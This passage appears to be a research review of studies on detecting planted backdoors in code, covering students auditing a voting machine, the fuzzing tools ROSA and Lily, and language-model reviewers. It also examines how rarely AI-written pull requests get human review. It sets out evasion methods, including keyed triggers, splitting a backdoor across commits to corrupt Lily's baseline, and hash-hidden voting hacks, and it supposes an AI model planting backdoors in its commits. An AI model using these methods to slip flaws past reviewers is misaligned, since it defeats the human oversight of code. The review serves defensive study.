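The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence about backdoors, though, because a backdoor gives developers no reason to reverse a change until the trigger arrives.

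*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. Of those that did, 59% were reviewed only by AI, so a person reviewed about 16% of the total. In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, a person reviewed about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so the low total doesn't mean that people single out AI code for neglect.

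The reviews themselves differed more. In those projects, reviewed pull requests written by AI received about 0.6 human comments on average, compared with about 1.1 for those written by people. These averages exclude instructions to AI tools and other automated systems but still include remarks such as "thanks".

In some studies, AI code drew more comments than human code, but the number of comments is a poor measure of scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although people merged all five agents' work faster. A study by He and colleagues also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones. But Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes, in projects that had both kinds, were instructions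 to an AI tool.

Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the design and the code without help from an AI. The auditors would grade the answers. If the grade was too low, work on that piece would stop, along with any release that depends on it, until the staff could explain it.

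These audits also use a grade, a threshold and a consequence, but they grade people's understanding instead of the code. Bodkin and colleagues designed them to reveal a general loss of understanding, and sampling is better for that than for finding a single backdoor. If auditors picked one piece of work in 100 at random, they would miss a single planted flaw 99% of the time. The prospect of an audit might still make staff read more of the code they approve.

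## How well reviewers and tools find planted backdoors

Whether a reviewer can trust code after reading it depends on how often careful readers miss planted flaws. Researchers estimate this by planting backdoors and measuring the detection rate, the share that a reviewer or tool catches. Measuring false alarms also requires clean code, which some experiments did not include.

### Students auditing a voting machine

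*Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004) describes an exercise in a graduate security course at Rice University. Pairs of students received the code of a simple electronic voting machine, about 2,000 lines of Java, and had two weeks to rig it without getting caught. Each pair then received two machines that other pairs had rigged and had a week to find the flaws. They could rely on their memory of the original code but couldn't use a computer to compare it with the rigged versions.

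Several pairs designed their hacks to escape testing. One hack changed votes only on terminals numbered above two, because the students expected testers to set up no more than two. Another began only after a certain number of votes and recognised the favoured candidate by comparing a hash of each name with a stored number, so the name didn't appear in the planted code. As with SUNBURST's lists, an auditor could recover the name by hashing every name on the ballot.

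The subtlest hack changed how the program decided whether two candidates were the same person. If one candidate's name was the beginning of another's, as with "Ann Lee" and "Ann Leeson", the program combined their votes under one name and dropped the other from the results. Other pairs planted secret PINs that let anyone vote without permission. They chose numbers that already appeared elsewhere in the code, such as the network port number 1776.

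Two pairs audited each machine. At least one pair found each hack, with one exception, and both pairs found about two in three. An average pair therefore found roughly four in five. Both pairs missed an extra start-up option that disconnected a voting terminal from the console that checks PINs. Some auditors also noticed planted code, such as the hack that merged candidates, without working out what it did. Under suspicion-based review, that would have been enough to send the code back.

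The auditors had advantages that most reviewers lack. They knew the original program, which was short, clean and well commented, and they knew that someone had tampered with it. But they were also students with other courses. The app-store trial included harmless apps, whereas every machine in this exercise was rigged, so the exercise couldn't measure how often the auditors would have wrongly flagged clean code.

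It is also unclear how the result would carry over to larger programs. A Diebold voting machine had over 50,000 lines of code. Bannet and colleagues quote an employee of a firm that had reviewed it, who gave malicious code hidden there a 99.9% chance of escaping notice. That figure is the employee's opinion rather than a measurement.

### Experts reviewing Pvote

Ka-Ping Yee, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to make voting software short enough to review thoroughly. *Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features* presents his program Pvote, which has 460 lines of Python. He counts over 31,000 lines in the software of a Diebold machine, excluding comments and blank lines.

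Pvote is short because officials prepare a data file before the election that contains every screen image and sound clip and specifies what each touch or key press does. Anyone can inspect the file and try out the ballot on their own computer. Yee also required the program to behave the same way in an election as in testing, whatever earlier voters had done. Confirming this would rule out triggers based on the date or the number of votes so far.

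Yee and the computer scientist David Wagner then tested whether expert reviewers could find a backdoor in Pvote. Wagner describes the test in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). They told the reviewers that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one deliberate bug. They had chosen a bug that the usual pre-election test would miss, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the count.

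The reviewers could question Yee as they worked, but he warned them to treat him as an adversary who might lie. To save time, he promised to answer truthfully any question whose answer they could check themselves, such as how a Python feature works. A company could use the same rule when questioning an AI about code the AI wrote, since a checkable answer is useful even if reviewers don't trust its source.

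Wagner posted the altered code as a puzzle for readers and didn't say in his post how the original reviewers did. A detection rate from this test would be close to the best people could achieve, because few reviewers know that there is a backdoor and which 100 lines to search. The test was also easier than reviewing a hostile author's program, because Yee had written Pvote to be easy to check and added the bug afterwards, whereas a hostile author can design the whole program around a backdoor.

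### Fuzzing with ROSA

People read code slowly, so other researchers have tried to automate the search. The fuzzing tool ROSA first fuzzes the program briefly and stores the resulting inputs as examples of normal use. It then fuzzes for much longer, and matches each new input with a stored one that the program should treat the same way. If the two inputs lead to different system calls, ROSA reports a possible backdoor.

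Users have to find the right length for the first phase for each program and computer. If the phase is too long, the fuzzer may hit the trigger, and ROSA will store the backdoor's behaviour as normal. A phase that is too short leaves ROSA with few examples of normal use and causes more false alarms.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 programs with one backdoor each. Seven of the backdoors were real, and the researchers invented the other ten and planted them in programs often used to compare fuzzers. They fuzzed each program ten times, for eight hours each time. ROSA found all 17 backdoors, taking an hour and a half on average, and a person had to examine about seven suspicious behaviours. Stringer, the static tool that looks for fixed pieces of text, was faster but found only four of the 17 and raised 44 times as many false alarms.

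ROSA doesn't need source code, so a company could use it to check a router's firmware before installing the router. Hours of fuzzing and several false alarms are acceptable for such a check but would be too much for a project that accepts many changes a day.

### Checking each change with Lily

Lily, the later tool by the same researchers, checks only whether the latest change added a backdoor. A project can run it on each commit (a recorded change to the code), and a Linux distribution can use the same ten-minute run on each new release of a program before distributing it to users.

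For each input, Lily records which types of system call the program makes, such as reading a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input meets two conditions:

1. The new version responds with a combination of types that it doesn't produce on any of the inputs saved from earlier fuzzing.
2. The old version doesn't produce that combination on the same input.

The first condition picks out unusual behaviour and the second picks out new behaviour. Kokkonis and colleagues measured how often each condition would raise a false alarm by itself:

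| Alarm raised for | False alarms per commit run | False alarms per release run |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour | 14% | 20% |
| New behaviour | 10% | 58% |
| Behaviour that is both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

New behaviour in a release is a poor sign of a backdoor because honest developers add so much of it. Most of this behaviour is normal for the new version, though, because the saved inputs also produce it.

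The researchers used 13 open-source programs from the ROSA test and ran Lily 20 times on each change. Lily caught the backdoor in 233 of 260 runs on 13 backdoored commits (90%) and in 828 of 1,000 runs on 50 backdoored releases (83%). It caught every backdoor at least once. The rate varied between programs and was only 39% for releases of the image library libpng. Kokkonis and colleagues blame the old fuzz harnesses in such releases, which reached too little of the code.

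Lily raised 17 false alarms in 8,640 runs on 432 ordinary commits and 43 in 1,000 runs on 50 ordinary releases. Four large merges in PHP caused 12 of the 17 alarms on commits, and two releases of the sound library libsndfile caused 40 of the 43 on releases. Lily flagged those two releases every time it checked them, so running it again would not have cleared them.

A false alarm from Lily takes little time to check because the report lists the changed lines that led to the suspicious system calls. These reports averaged 12 lines or fewer for every program, even PHP, whose successive releases differed by more than two million lines. In each backdoored release, the reported lines were enough to reveal the backdoor.

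Three of the 13 backdoors were copies of real ones in PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and the researchers invented the rest. All had triggers that a fuzzer can find, such as a smiley in a user name, a secret FTP command or a certain value in an image file.

### Ways around Lily

A keyed trigger would defeat both tools. Kokkonis and colleagues concede that cryptographic checks like the one in xz can stop a fuzzer from reaching the backdoor code, although the unreached code may draw a reviewer's attention. They didn't test the xz backdoor. With a keyed trigger, Lily's detection rate would fall from 90% to close to zero, unless the planted code also did something unusual before the trigger arrived.

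An attacker can also corrupt Lily's record of normal behaviour by splitting the backdoor across two commits. The first commit adds the code that tests for the trigger, but no payload. The fuzzer finds inputs that take the new branch and saves them. The second commit adds the payload. When Lily runs the saved inputs on the new version to record its normal behaviour, some of them set off the backdoor, and Lily accepts the result as normal.

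Kokkonis and colleagues simulated this by adding 100 triggering inputs to the saved ones. Detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards any saved input that leads to different system calls in the old and new versions, restored the original detection rates but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases. They suggest using the stricter mode on a random sample of changes, so that an attacker who adds triggering inputs always risks detection.

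Splitting an attack into steps doesn't alone help an attacker. In 2021, one commit added a backdoor to PHP's code repository, a second removed it, and a third restored it. When the researchers replayed these commits, Lily flagged each of the two additions in 80% of runs and never flagged the removal.

An attacker might do better by using only combinations of system calls that the program already makes. For example, a backdoor that logged the attacker in as an ordinary user might make the same calls as any successful login. Kokkonis and colleagues can't rule this out but think it would be difficult in practice. Several of their test backdoors used only types of call that the program already made, but Lily still caught them in most runs because the combinations were new.

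### A small language model as reviewer

A language model can read code without running it, so in principle it can notice a keyed trigger's comparison even though that comparison stops a fuzzer. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) tested whether stricter coding rules make this kind of review easier. The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, a Google model small enough to run on a home computer, and the code was about 500 lines of Python that score AI models on multiple-choice questions.

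Winninger wrote two versions of the program, one plain and one strict, that behaved identically. In the strict version, automatic tools enforced precise data types and prevented the program from altering finished records. Comments in each file also listed conditions that the code must always meet. In half the tests, a documentation tool gave the reviewer short descriptions of the other code that each function used.

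Winninger specified 11 backdoors, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them into the program. None of them affected the program's ordinary tests. One marked an answer as correct whenever the question's identifier ended in "_x". Another began to return invented scores after 100 calls, while the test set had only 20 questions.

The reviewer looked at one function at a time and answered separate questions about it, such as whether the code matched its description and whether it had undeclared side effects.

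| Version of the code | Documentation tool | Backdoors found, of 11 | Findings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 6 | 100% |
| Plain | Yes | 9 | 100% |
| Strict | No | 9 | 88.9% |
| Strict | Yes | 10 | 95.7% |

Most of the improvement came from backdoors that broke a written condition. For example, one function calculated each category's results correctly only if the questions arrived sorted by category. In the plain version, the function had a one-line comment, and the reviewer missed the flaw. In the strict version, a comment stated that the questions could arrive in any order, and the reviewer noticed that the code contradicted it.

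It is unclear how much of this is due to the coding rules. In one of Winninger's two descriptions of the plain version's test, the reviewer also received the project's central list of conditions, and in the other it saw only the function. If the second description is right, the strict version may have helped mainly by giving the reviewer a specification to compare the code with.

The reviewer missed one backdoor in all four tests. It was a line that skipped any record marked "_skip", which looks like ordinary data cleaning. Nothing in the tests or the written conditions made that line look wrong, so it is a small example of a planted flaw that passes for honest code.

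Winninger warns that the result depends on how the model is prompted. In an earlier trial with eight backdoors, the model received one prompt per function. It found five backdoors in the plain version without the documentation tool but only four in the strict version with it, which reverses the effect. Winninger's explanation is that such a small model reports the first striking problem in a function and stops, and that giving it more to read makes this worse.

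He calls the experiment preliminary, and with only 11 backdoors in one small program, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance. The scoring was also generous, since a finding counted if it named the right file and contained one of a list of keywords, even if it didn't show a full understanding of the backdoor.

The last column of the table can also give too favourable an impression, because the program had a backdoor about every 45 lines. A figure below 100% means that the reviewer reported at least one backdoor that wasn't there in 500 lines. At that rate, it would report at least 2,000 in a clean million-line program, all of them false.

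### Language models and compiled programs

The software company Quesma gave larger models the harder task of finding backdoors in compiled programs without the source code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested AI agents that could use Ghidra, a program from the US National Security Agency that helps analysts read machine code.

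Grabowski and colleagues planted the backdoors by hand in four open-source network programs, including the web server lighttpd and the SSH server Dropbear. One backdoor ran any command that arrived in an undocumented part of a web request. They made little effort to disguise the backdoors and think a skilled human analyst could spot them relatively easily.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result at finding planted backdoors, with a success rate of 49%. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a later ranking of 26 models, puts it second and lists the older Claude Opus 4.5 at 37%. Models have been improving at this task, so these figures may soon be out of date. The tests also used backdoors that nobody tried hard to hide, and a hostile author would hide them better.

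Some of the tasks used clean programs to measure false alarms. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5* lists at least seven such tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had a perfect score. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the model made only about three attempts at each task. A model that wrongly flagged one clean program in ten would still have about an 11% chance of making no mistakes in 21 attempts, three at each of seven tasks. A model can also do well on clean programs by seldom reporting anything, and GPT-5's overall success rate was only 38%.

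### When backdoors are rare

Backdoors were far more common in these tests than they are in real projects. Suppose one commit in 100,000 contains a backdoor. That rate is not extreme, since PHP has received about 70,000 commits since 2011 and two of them were part of the 2021 attack.

If a project ran Lily on 100,000 such commits, it could expect 0.9 detections, since Lily catches 90% of backdoors that a fuzzer can reach, and about 200 false alarms, since Lily raises one on 0.2% of the other 99,999 commits. The chance that any given alarm is real would be less than 0.5%, even though Lily classifies more than 99% of commits correctly.

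Kokkonis and colleagues also report results for a classifier by Ganz and colleagues that judges contributors' behaviour from the project's history. Because it doesn't run the code, it could catch a backdoor with a keyed trigger that no fuzzer reaches. It detected 15 of 19 attacks (79%), but its false-alarm rate averaged 10.75%. At that rate, it would raise about 10,750 false alarms on the same 100,000 commits, compared with about 2,500 for Lily's stricter mode.

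Whether 200 false alarms are too many depends on how long each takes to check. If a reviewer needs five minutes to read the dozen or so lines in a report, checking all 200 would take about 17 hours, whereas skimming 100,000 commits at one minute each would take nearly 1,700. The greater danger may be that a reviewer who has dismissed 200 alarms in a row will also dismiss the real one.

The project could reduce false alarms by running Lily twice and acting only if both runs raise an alarm. Based on the results for each commit, this would cut the false alarms to a few dozen and the expected detections to about 0.8. These estimates are rough because all 17 false alarms in the experiment came from seven commits.

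A larger share of alarms is real when the author is more likely to be hostile. Suppose an AI model plants a backdoor in one commit in 100, again with triggers that a fuzzer can reach. Among 100,000 of its commits, Lily would catch about 900 of the 1,000 backdoors and raise about 195 false alarms, so about 82% of alarms would be real. A reviewer who confirms one backdoor should therefore take later alarms about the same author's code much more seriously.
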